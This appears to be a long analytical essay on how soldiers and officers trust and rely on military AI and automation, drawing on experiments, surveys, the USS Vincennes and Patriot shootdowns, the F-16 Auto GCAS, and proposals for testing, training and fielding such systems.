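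Refusing good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected a correct identification before shooting down an airliner. In the experiment, cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4% of cases and the public in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. They conclude that it is far more common than automation bias and that West Point's training does not reduce it.

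That conclusion looks unreliable. Each of the 236 cadets saw five easier aircraft, and an AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, so there should have been about 524 cases with AI advice. The reported total is 516, which suggests that it includes all such cases, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. About half of these, or 258, should have involved correct advice. The paper counts 229 cases of aversion, which would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions.

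The likely reason is that cadets counted as "following" advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who called an aircraft friendly, saw the AI give the same answer and kept it would count as averse to algorithms. Since cadets usually identified the practice aircraft correctly, many of the 44.4% may have been right from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of self-confidence rather than distrust of the machine. To measure aversion, they would need to count only cases in which correct advice contradicted the respondent.

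The experiment also covers only one kind of over-reliance, acting on a bad recommendation. It can't show whether cadets would miss a hostile aircraft because the software had raised no alarm, since they always answered before the adviser did.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides better evidence of aversion. Researchers built a replica of a real system that recommends targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

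*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives more detail about what appears to be the same work, which Shereshevsky did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

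The West Point cadets treated human and machine advice alike, but the Israelis did not. This may be because a cadet who misidentified an aircraft had only made a mistake in a survey, while the Israelis had to imagine killing bystanders. The previous section's threshold is also higher when an error would do more harm, but greater harm alone is no reason to hold software to a higher standard than an intelligence officer. The Israelis may have thought the software was less accurate or expected more blame for trusting it.

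The effect of the extra detail is harder to reconcile with the claim that missing verification causes distrust. People became more willing to act on the software's recommendations after learning more about the case in front of them, rather than about how often the software is right. The details might have helped them check the recommendation themselves, which would make the change sensible, or they might have made a bad recommendation look better. Either way, an army can change how much its people rely on a system without running another trial of it.

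### What people trust and what they will use

Trust was a poor guide to reliance in a comparison of West Point cadets with the public. The cadets' average trust score was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the public's was 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting, but much less likely to think it more accurate than humans.

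Most of the evidence on more senior officers concerns trust alone. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the armed forces will choose generals and admirals. Nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings, according to Lushenko's Brookings commentary *Trust but verify* (2024).

He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate several descriptions that differ at random in many ways at once, so that the researcher can separate the effect of each feature. Each officer read nine accounts of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war. The accounts varied in nine respects, including the system's precision, its autonomy, the number of civilians killed and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. These were some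 of the average effects:

| Feature of the system | Compared with | Change in trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 civilian deaths | −0.31 |

Neighbouring answers on the five-point scale are 0.25 apart, so raising precision from moderate to maximum moved the average officer's answer by a little less than half a step. Civilian deaths mattered almost three times as much. International regulation increased trust, but officers trusted a system under American regulation about as much.

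Officers want accurate systems. One wrote that they would want "precision above 95 percent" for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. But Lushenko told the officers each system's precision as a fact, whereas an officer in the field has only someone's estimate. The survey therefore can't show whether officers would have trusted a 95% figure more if it came from thorough testing than if a vendor claimed it without evidence.

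The scenario also fits the article's subject only loosely. Lushenko presents his results as evidence about AI in strategic deliberations, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but his respondents read about army forces adopting a technology in a war that had already begun. Many of the descriptions sound like a weapon or a drone. The results are probably more informative about such equipment than about software that advises a president.

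A month later he gave the survey to nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares officers at civilian universities. They trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, particularly if these contributed most to the mission. This doesn't fit easily with the caution of the West Point cadets. But the two groups had different training, and accepting an inaccurate system on a questionnaire is easier than acting on its advice about a particular aircraft.

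Low trust doesn't always stop people from wanting to use a system. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) ran a conjoint experiment in the United States on armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, driverless cars and social media moderation. They proposed that people's willingness to use AI can exceed their trust in it, and ran a second experiment to find out why. *Beyond the machine*, a later article on public trust, cites their work among several studies that point to this paradox, and attributes it to a tension between how people weigh benefits against risks and their reservations about privacy, bias and control.

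According to Lushenko's summary of the experiment, greater accuracy and more human control increased public support, while changes in regulation did not. The officers did care about regulation, which he attributes partly to their training in the laws of war. He suggests that outside oversight might also spread the blame when something goes wrong.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reported the same paradox among officers, who can endorse systems they don't trust, and called this a serious problem. Such endorsement can be rational, since a doubtful system may still be better than none. But it undermines the claim that missing verification leads to refusal, because an officer may distrust a system that hasn't been properly tested, for that very reason, and still approve it.

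These surveys of trust and support are good evidence of which features officers care about, but weaker evidence of what officers would do, because the respondents did not face the consequences of their answers. An officer could rate a system 4 out of 5, or say he would approve it, without putting any soldiers at risk.

### Seeing mistakes and reading scores

Users also learn about a system by watching it work. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some people watch a statistical model make forecasts, including some bad ones, before choosing whether to rely on it or on a human. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* describes this pattern as well documented in its literature review.

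This is a problem for anyone who hopes testing will produce reliance, because a long trial of a good system will usually include some mistakes. If software is right 95% of the time, an officer who watches 59 trials has a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. The trials might give her good reason to use the software and still put her off using it. Reading a summary such as "56 out of 59 correct" might put her off less than watching the software mistake a fuel truck for a launcher, but nobody seems to have compared the two with soldiers.

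Later experiments support this finding but also limit it. Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, found that after one piece of bad advice, people reduced their reliance on a computer more than on a human adviser. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey themselves found, in *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2018), that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

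The two sets of results are compatible if people begin with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. Lushenko cites a review by Glikson and Woolley, which found that trust in AI often starts high and falls as people see it make mistakes. If so, soldiers may rely more on an untested system they have never seen fail than on an older one whose faults they know.

Some loss of trust is also healthy. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people followed wrong advice more often when their software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who had seen the software make mistakes presumably kept checking it. So a soldier who relies less on a system after watching it fail may be overreacting to one mistake or may have learned something useful.

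A user who can't watch a system for long may rely on the confidence score it gives each answer, like the 91% on the artillery officer's screen. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such scores are wrong. They gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. For each puzzle, participants gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI's suggestion, expressed with high, medium or low confidence, and then gave a final answer.

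The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on ten of the puzzles. Its confidence was accurate on eight puzzles (high for a right suggestion or low for a wrong one), reversed on seven, and medium on the other five.

| | Accurate confidence | Inaccurate confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in correct answers after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Automation bias (odds ratio) | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Rejection of right advice (odds ratio) | 0.54 | 6.29 |
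| Average usefulness rating (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the harmful response was more common than the helpful one. People who had started with the wrong answer mostly kept it when the AI gave the right answer with low confidence. People were more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI's wrong suggestion came with high confidence than when it came with low confidence.

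The most worrying figures are in the last row of the table. Accurate confidence helped people ten times as much as inaccurate confidence, but they rated the advice almost equally useful. The difference in ratings is statistically significant but tiny on a four-point scale. People responded more to how sure the AI sounded, rating its suggestions 2.48 when its confidence was high and 1.87 when it was low. If the artillery officer is like them, she will act on the "91%" on her screen without being able to tell whether it is accurate.

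Participants solved puzzles on their own devices with nothing at stake, which is very different from targeting. Real software is also unlikely to give exactly reversed confidence scores on so many answers, although its scores could be far too high in a wood that was not in its training data. The experiment still suggests that testing can improve decisions without changing anyone's opinion of the system. If testers check the scores against the truth and engineers correct them, the officer will follow the correct labels more and the wrong ones less, even if she never hears about the test.

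### From a label to a test

People were more likely to follow an adviser when they read that it had been through extensive testing and training. The labels were assigned at random, which rules out most other explanations, so the experiments support a causal link from reading about testing to reliance. The effect was 3.9 points among cadets, less than 2 among the general public, and close to zero among young civilians with a university education.

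The evidence that testing itself changes reliance is weaker. No experiment covered here compared a system that testers had actually examined with one that they hadn't, or a short trial with a long one. In a real test programme, engineers fix faults, users watch the system fail, and testers write a report that most users never read. Some of these would increase reliance and others would reduce it, so testing could raise or lower reliance overall.

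There is even less support for the claim that people refuse to rely on systems nobody has verified. Even the less favourable label said that testing was under way, so no cadet had to decide what to do with advice from a completely untested system. In the nine-country survey, people followed an AI still under test nearly as often as a tested one. Some of them may have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the advice. The researchers can't subtract these changes, because people who received no advice had no chance to change their answers.

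A better experiment would give all officers the same advice but vary what they read about the software that produced it. One group would read nothing about testing, and a second would read that nobody had tested the software. A third would read that it had been right in 19 of 20 trials, and a fourth that it had been right in 190 of 200. The researchers would then count how often officers in each group accepted advice that contradicted their first answer. Comparing the last two groups would show whether officers care about the number of trials when the success rate is the same.

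Such an experiment would have to be large. Researchers would need about 630 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the cadets', and about 9,600 to have the same chance of detecting one as small as the 1.7-point difference in the nine-country survey. A hundred war-college officers making ten decisions each would supply 250 per group.

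## Correcting trust that is too low or too high

In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner after acting on spoken reports that contradicted their own accurate radar data. In 2003 American missile crews shot down friendly aircraft that their computers had wrongly classified as missiles. The cruiser's crew relied too little on their equipment and the missile crews relied too much on theirs, so a general order to trust the equipment more would have helped the cruiser but made the missile batteries more dangerous. Neither system used modern machine learning, but the crews, like the artillery officer, had to decide quickly whether to act on a computer's output.

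### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield also used by Iranian fighters. Seven minutes later the captain, William Rogers, decided to fire, and two missiles destroyed the airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system linked its radar, displays and missiles.

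The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes show that the airliner was climbing steadily and was at 12,950 feet, flying at 385 knots, when the ship fired its missiles. Crew members remembered it at about 7,800 feet and descending, at a speed of about 445 knots. The investigators found that one man's figure of 7,800 feet matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea.

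The crew also thought the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. Aircraft transponders answer a radio query with a code, and Flight 655 answered only in a mode that both civil and military aircraft use. But one operator's separate indicator showed a military code that Iranian F-14s had used. He had left the indicator pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The Aegis computer never attached that code to the flight.

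Aegis had not identified the aircraft, although Kahn and colleagues describe the crew as rejecting a correct identification. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that nobody had advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew had the correct altitude and transponder code, and had to work out the rest themselves.

A sailor who was sure the aircraft was an F-14 kept calling out, eventually shouting, that it was losing altitude. The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have checked the altitude on the screen in front of him, but he passed the report on without doing so. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Navy medical experts suggested that the sailor had unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit the attack he expected.

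The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the aircraft to be no threat. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account from the Navy's history office, reports that he took it for an airliner but didn't pass this on because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. Aegis did give the ship a better picture, but the crew was not using it as he assumed.

Cox also explains the reports of a dive differently. Aegis first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that the Sides was using. The number 4474 went to an American jet descending towards its carrier. Cox writes that when Rogers asked about 4474, he got correct information about the jet instead of the airliner. A Naval Postgraduate School paper, *The Vicennes incident*, examines a similar possibility. The investigators ruled out a mix-up, but only because no second aircraft had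 carried the number 4131. Their own timeline lists another aircraft under 4474, about 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew remembered.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If stress distorted what the sailor saw, the Navy needed crews who check one another's reports against the display. If the reused number misled Rogers, a small software change would have helped more than training.

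Better use of the data might not have saved the airliner. The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer data alone. But Crowe doubted that the altitude would have been decisive, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still attack.

Still, there were signs of trouble before Rogers fired. The altitudes being called out did not match those on several consoles. One officer, who had seen the aircraft climbing, jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but nobody followed up on the warning. The crew also had trouble operating their consoles, which a drill could have revealed earlier. One operator requested a guidance radar more than 20 times, but the system could not assign one until a colleague had finished his own steps. That colleague kept pressing "engage" without having selected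 a weapon.

Pentagon officials announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe also wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that a captain would not have to depend on someone shouting it.

### Patriot in 2003

In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 after mistaking each aircraft for a missile. According to the board of inquiry findings that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The Tornado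 also sent no signal identifying it as friendly, probably because its transponder had failed.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the software, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. Their battery was also operating without its normal links to headquarters, so they had nobody to ask. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

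The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the war in Iraq was very different. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles. If every sortie had passed a Patriot once and the software had misclassified only 1 in 10,000 of them as a missile, it would have produced about four false missile warnings alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its missile warnings would then have been wrong, which a crew trained for mass attacks would have had no reason to expect.

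Commanders responded by ordering the batteries into manual mode, and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions. But manual mode only helps if the human does more than confirm the computer's classification. Clark and McLemore say the battery that hit the Tornado was in automated mode, while the British board describes a crew deciding whether to engage, which would mean a human approved the shot.

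In the F/A-18 case, human control failed in a different way. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes a crew who saw what looked like a ballistic missile and were ordered to make their launchers ready. The system was in automatic firing mode, so making the launchers ready was enough to fire them.

An army could have found this over-reliance before the war by including friendly aircraft that resembled missiles in exercises and counting how often crews questioned the software's classification. If a crew never rejects a classification, the software may be perfect, but it is more likely that the crew isn't checking.

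### A system that pilots came to trust

Most pilots seem to have accepted the Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, even though it takes control of a fighter away from its pilot. The Air Force began installing it in operational F-16s in 2014. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could still avoid the ground, the software rolls it upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and hands back control.

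Its designers worked to three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. They put preventing collisions last because a system that put it first would have pulled up early and often, including when a pilot was flying low on purpose. Pilots had learned to ignore older ground-warning systems because of their false alarms. Some feared that this one would take the controls during a fight, and a pilot who switched it off for that reason would get no protection from it.

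In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), Joseph Lyons and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in the system depended on whether it avoided unnecessary activations, whether its recovery manoeuvre resembled the one they would have flown, and whether training demonstrated its reliability. Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). These pilots generally trusted the system, partly because they had heard of lives it had saved, though many kept a healthy scepticism.

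The research also found some risks of over-reliance. The display warns pilots when the system is about to act, and Ho and colleagues thought this cue might change how pilots fly, presumably by letting them use it to judge how low they can go. In a separate survey, Lyons and colleagues found that novice pilots trusted the system about as much as experienced ones did but were more prone to complacency, a difference that a questionnaire measuring only trust would have missed.

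By the early 2020s the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited the system with saving more than ten aircraft. In one case from 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived and would almost certainly have crashed if the system had not pulled it up.

Trust in the artillery officer's software is harder to build than trust in the F-16's collision-avoidance system. It is clear whether an F-16 was about to hit a mountain, but after a strike people may never agree on what was in the vehicle. An unnecessary pull-up usually delays a pilot by a few seconds, while an unnecessary salvo can kill people. The artillery software also has to identify targets that an enemy may have disguised.

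### The X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that AI software can fly, with safety pilots aboard who can take over. In 2023 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. They announced that the safety pilots had not needed to switch the AI off during the dogfights, and that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

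Those flights are good evidence that the software can manoeuvre a fighter, but not that it does so reliably. Even if all 21 had gone perfectly with the same version of the software, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be about 13% per flight. The software kept changing, so the limit for the final version is higher.

DARPA's programme measured trust in a different aircraft, a small L-29 jet trainer that the University of Iowa had fitted with sensors. While the aircraft manoeuvred, the pilot under study managed a simulated battle on a screen. Researchers recorded where the pilot was looking and physiological signs such as stress. A pilot who keeps glancing up from the battle to see what the aircraft is doing probably doesn't trust it to fly itself.

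This records what pilots do when the machine's performance matters, but the results are ambiguous. Hard turns raise a pilot's heart rate whether or not he trusts the software, and an experienced pilot may look outside from habit. A pilot who never looks up may have good reason for confidence, or may trust the software too much, as the Patriot crew did. Researchers can only tell which by comparing how often pilots look up with how often the software needs correcting.

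Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the AI-controlled X-62A for about an hour in May 2024. The Associated Press reported that he had seen enough to trust the AI with deciding whether to launch weapons. An hour of impressive flying is very little evidence that the AI can make that decision well, because the decision depends on identifying targets and judging who else might be hurt.

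### What Tate would add to design and testing

*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) argues that some engineers are mistaken when they speak of "building in" trust, as if it were a property of the machine. The paper calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well when people use it correctly, dependably avoids doing anything undesirable, and will dependably be used correctly by the people meant to work with it.

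Aegis on the Vincennes met the first of these conditions, since its sensor data were accurate, but not the last. A self-driving car that suddenly needs its driver to take over after hours of boredom also fails the last condition, even if the handover works perfectly in the laboratory, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them.

Tate's second argument is that the people involved have different needs. A commander or purchasing official needs assurance, which he defines as enough justified confidence to authorise the system for specified uses, and testing can supply the evidence for it. An operator needs to rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong, which also depends on interface design, training and time spent with the system.

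Designers also have to try the system with its users, often by trial and error, to find out how people will use it and what information they need from it. Tate warns against leaving this until after the system is in service, because its hardware and software partly determine how it works with people, and new training or a new screen may not fix any problems. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that getting Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will also require new doctrine, training and permissions.

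Tate's claim depends partly on what counts as testing. If it includes long trials with ordinary operators, testing can do much of what he says it can't. Auto GCAS also suggests that designers can do more to build trust than he allows, since the rule against impeding pilots removed their main reason for switching the system off. But on the whole the case supports Tate, because the designers knew about that reason only after pilots had spent years complaining about earlier systems, and trust still grew with training and with stories of pilots saved.

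### Practising on failures

The Tornado crew's training is the clearest argument for showing operators how their system fails. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) cite experiments in which people's trust changed when they learned how reliable a tool was or why it might fail. They recommend putting the system through increasingly difficult scenarios, partly to check that it follows its governing principles and partly so that operators see it under many conditions.

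Ordinary exercises may not provide enough failures to learn from. If 5% of the launcher software's labels are wrong, an officer who sees 40 labels in an exercise will see about two errors, which may have nothing in common. Trainers could instead show her 20 known errors together. She might then notice that most involve netting and a low sun, which is more useful than knowing that the software is right 95% of the time.

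Training on a collection of errors could also make her too suspicious. If half the labels she sees in training are wrong, she may keep rejecting labels in the field, where nearly all are right. Trainers should therefore tell her the measured error rate for each condition, and follow the collection of errors with cases in which labels are wrong about as often as they are in the field.

Training on known failures can't prepare an operator for a failure that nobody has found, and an enemy will be looking for one. It may at least get the operator used to the idea that a label given with high confidence can be wrong. Lyons and colleagues cite a review which found that failures hurt performance most when the system had been carrying out actions by itself. Operators of the most automated systems therefore probably need this practice most, although they have the least to do on an ordinary day.

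### Explanations and self-reports

A system could also explain its output. If the launcher software highlighted the part of the image that produced the label, the officer might see that the software had reacted to a fallen tree. *Speed Alone Won't Bridge the AI Trust Gap* (2025), an article in the electronic warfare magazine JED, describes user studies by Jeff Druce's team at the contractor Charles River Analytics. The team built scenarios in which AI agents did well in some situations and badly in others. People who received explanations understood the agents better, used them more effectively and trusted them more. Druce called all three results statistically significant.

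Users made better use of the agents, which is encouraging and is the result that matters. The overall increase in trust may be good or bad, because explanations that worked should have lowered trust in situations where the agents did badly. JED doesn't give the size of any effect, and Druce's company develops the explanation software.

Wood is more doubtful about explanations. He points out that an explanation can be as opaque as the system it describes, and that a wrong one may damage trust more than having none. It can also give the user a false sense of security. He thinks explanations help mainly when the person already knows the system well, and that only studies of real teams can settle the question. Tate adds that operators and regulators will generally need different explanations. An officer with only twenty seconds also needs an explanation short enough to read in that time.

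The system could also report when it is likely to be wrong. Lyons and colleagues describe software that monitors itself at runtime and reports to the operator. The launcher software could similarly put a warning flag on doubtful labels.

Suppose 90 of every 100 labels are right, and the software flags 8 of the 10 wrong labels and 9 of the 90 right ones. Of the 83 labels without a flag, 81 are right, or about 98%. The officer can act on those more readily and send a second drone to check the other 17. The flags are a large improvement even though the software recognises launchers no better than before.

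But the flag also needs testing. Suppose that in an unfamiliar wood only 70 of 100 labels are right, and the software flags just 6 of the 30 wrong ones and 7 of the right ones. The labels without a flag are now right only 72% of the time, but an officer who has learned to rely on them will still expect 98%. In the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, people hardly noticed when a simulated AI's confidence was misleading. Testers should try the software's self-reports in conditions that the developers never saw, because self-reports are both most useful and most likely to be wrong when conditions have changed.

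### A handler for each system

Wood's 2026 proposal goes further than training by giving each opaque system a long-term human handler, as armies do with combat dogs. The handler would join while developers were still training the system, learn what data they used, watch it make mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler would decide whether to use the system and would be responsible for stopping a strike that seemed too dangerous. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find out what had gone wrong and would have a say in any retraining.

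Much of this answers Tate's complaint. The handler gains a long familiarity with the system that a test report can't provide, and everyone knows who is responsible for deciding to use it. Most soldiers receive finished equipment and never see the failures that its developers spent months correcting.

Wood acknowledges several limits to the comparison with dogs. Networked machines can repeat an error across a whole force, whereas a frightened dog makes one mistake in one place. Jamming or poisoned data may cause the error, so the handler has to look for different warning signs. Soldiers may also become too attached to a machine. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests pairing the handler with the software rather than the vehicle, so that the handler can accept losing the vehicle.

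There are practical problems too. If an army loads one program into a thousand drones, only a few of the handlers can have been present during its training. Soldiers change posts every few years and would take their experience with them. A handler who has spent two years with a system may be reluctant to report that it isn't good enough, especially if he helped train it.

Wood calls his account a sketch, and nobody seems to have tried the approach with a military AI system. It looks most practical for a small number of expensive systems that a unit keeps for years. For launcher software that runs on thousands of screens, an army could use the cheapest part of the idea by letting a few operators from each brigade spend a week trying to fool the software before their brigade receives it.

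### What a 97% score should change

Sometimes the case for more reliance comes from a trial in which the machine beats people. In DASH-3, the US Air Force gave military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain, and AI tools from several companies, the same kind of hypothetical problems, such as planning air strikes and gathering intelligence. An article from The National Interest, carried by the Bulgarian newspaper Trud, relays the Air Force's results:

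| | AI tools | Human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | Under a minute | About 19 minutes |
| Plans judged viable and tactically valid | 97% (best tool) | 48% (average) |

The participants also reported no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

The comparison slightly favors the machines because it sets the best tool against the average human. Suppose five companies each entered a tool that produces viable plans 90% of the time, and each tool wrote 33 plans. The chance that at least one tool would produce 32 or more viable plans, and so score at least 97%, would be 54%. An air force choosing a tool should ask how that particular tool scored and on how many plans, then test it again on new problems.

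Even so, luck in picking the winner can't plausibly explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%. A commander who had assumed that software couldn't plan an air strike should change his mind about problems like these. On these figures, if he rejects a machine's plan because it looks odd and has his staff write another, the new plan has a 48% chance of being viable. Starting again only makes sense if the odd-looking plan has a lower chance than that.

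He should be slower to apply the result elsewhere. A viable plan can still be worse than another, and the problems were hypothetical, with no enemy trying to corrupt the data. The trial also doesn't show whether officers can spot the 3% of plans that are bad. The tool saves about 18 minutes, and staff could spend some of that time checking the fuel, routes and timings.

So the score is a reason to let the tool draft plans, but not yet a reason to remove the people who check them. Some in the industry expect to go further. In *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026), Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes anti-drone weapons, describes starting with humans in the loop and eventually moving them outside it. Before a unit does that, it should find out whether the human checks improve the results.

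### Checking reliance in a unit

A unit can do this with a few hundred cases and a spreadsheet. For the launcher software, the procedure might be:

1. Collect drone footage of vehicles whose identity is known for certain, and sort it by conditions, such as open ground and woodland. The developers must not have used it for training.
2. Ask operators to decide "launcher" or "not a launcher" before they see the software's answer. Then show them the answer and record their final decision.
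3. Keep the cases in which the software contradicted the operator's first decision. Where they agreed, nobody can tell whether the operator relied on the software.
4. For each condition, count how often the software was right, and how often operators switched to its answer when it was right and when it was wrong.
5. Change one thing, such as the training or the rules for using the software, and repeat the test with new footage. Repeat it after every significant software update as well.

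The results might look like this:

| | Open ground | Woodland | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software contradicted the operator | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Software was right | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Operator switched when it was right | 54 | 40 | 94 |
| Operator switched when it was wrong | 5 | 38 | 43 |
| Final decision was right | 59 | 52 | 111 |

Operators trusted the software too little on open ground and too much in woodland. On open ground they made 59 correct decisions, and would have made 90 by always accepting the software's answer. In woodland they switched to the software's answer 78 times, although it was no better than chance when it disagreed with them. Their trust looks almost perfectly calibrated when the two conditions are combined, because the software was right in 70% of the disagreements and operators switched in 68.5% of them.

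The unit needs different remedies for open ground and woodland. On open ground, the commander could show operators these figures and ask them to override the software only when they can state a reason. In woodland, trusting the software more or less would barely change the number of correct decisions, because the operators can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The commander could require a second drone to look whenever the software and the operator disagree there, or turn the labels off.

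If the software is right in 90% of its disagreements with operators, and they can't tell which 10% it gets wrong, they will be right most often by switching to its answer every time. The goal therefore shouldn't be to make the rate of switching equal the software's accuracy. Whether being right 90% of the time is good enough to fire on is a separate question, which depends on the harm from a mistake.

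A small sample can also mislead him. Operators switched in 5 of the 10 open-ground cases where the software was wrong, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. To get more cases, he can add footage known to fool the software, as long as he leaves it out when calculating the software's accuracy.

Operators may also be more careful when they know they are being tested. Tate describes this "laboratory effect" among doctors reading medical images. The unit can reduce it by slipping cases with known answers into ordinary exercises and by promising not to use the results to grade individuals. Without that promise, operators would learn to give whatever answer would score best.

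## Fielding a system before its testing is complete

An official often has to decide whether to issue software to a unit before testing is complete. Suppose 4 of the first 40 objects that the launcher software labeled as launchers in trials were something else. The true error rate could easily be 5% or 20%. The official can wait for more trials, issue the software to a few units with limits on its use, or issue it to everyone and learn from the results.

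### Three ways to decide

Suppose the army has 20 units, and each would fire on one labelled vehicle a day. Four of the units have spare drones for a second look before firing, which catches two-thirds of the wrong labels and never rejects a right one. Hitting a launcher is again worth 1, and hitting anything else costs 9. The first month might then go like this:

| | Wait | Four units, with a second look | All 20 units |
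|---|---|---|---|
| **If 5% of labels are wrong** | | | |
| Launchers hit | 0 | 114 | 570 |
| Other vehicles hit | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Net value | 0 | 96 | 300 |
| **If 20% of labels are wrong** | | | |
| Launchers hit | 0 | 96 | 480 |
| Other vehicles hit | 0 | 8 | 120 |
| Net value | 0 | 24 | −600 |

Issuing the software to everyone is the best choice if the software works well, but would be disastrous if it doesn't. The limited trial does fairly well in either case, and the official also learns from it which kind of software he has. The second drones would catch about 4 wrong labels in the month if the error rate were 5%, and about 16 if it were 20%.

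Waiting is the worse choice in this example because the second look makes even poor software useful, and because the army is at war. In peacetime an army has no launchers to hit, so it loses little by finishing its tests. Faults are also much harder to fix once soldiers depend on the equipment. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983, partly because M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, according to a letter from lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

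The case for fielding a system early is strongest when an enemy is using the time. If the software is good, the army loses 240 on the table's scale for every month that the other 16 units go without it. Test results can also be out of date by the time they arrive. If trials take ten months and the developer releases a new version every four, two newer versions will be out before the army approves the first.

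ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order on defences against drones that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026. When testing points to low or manageable risk, officials must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. They must consider the risk of delay as well as the risk of use, and accept test results that another service has already obtained for the same threat.

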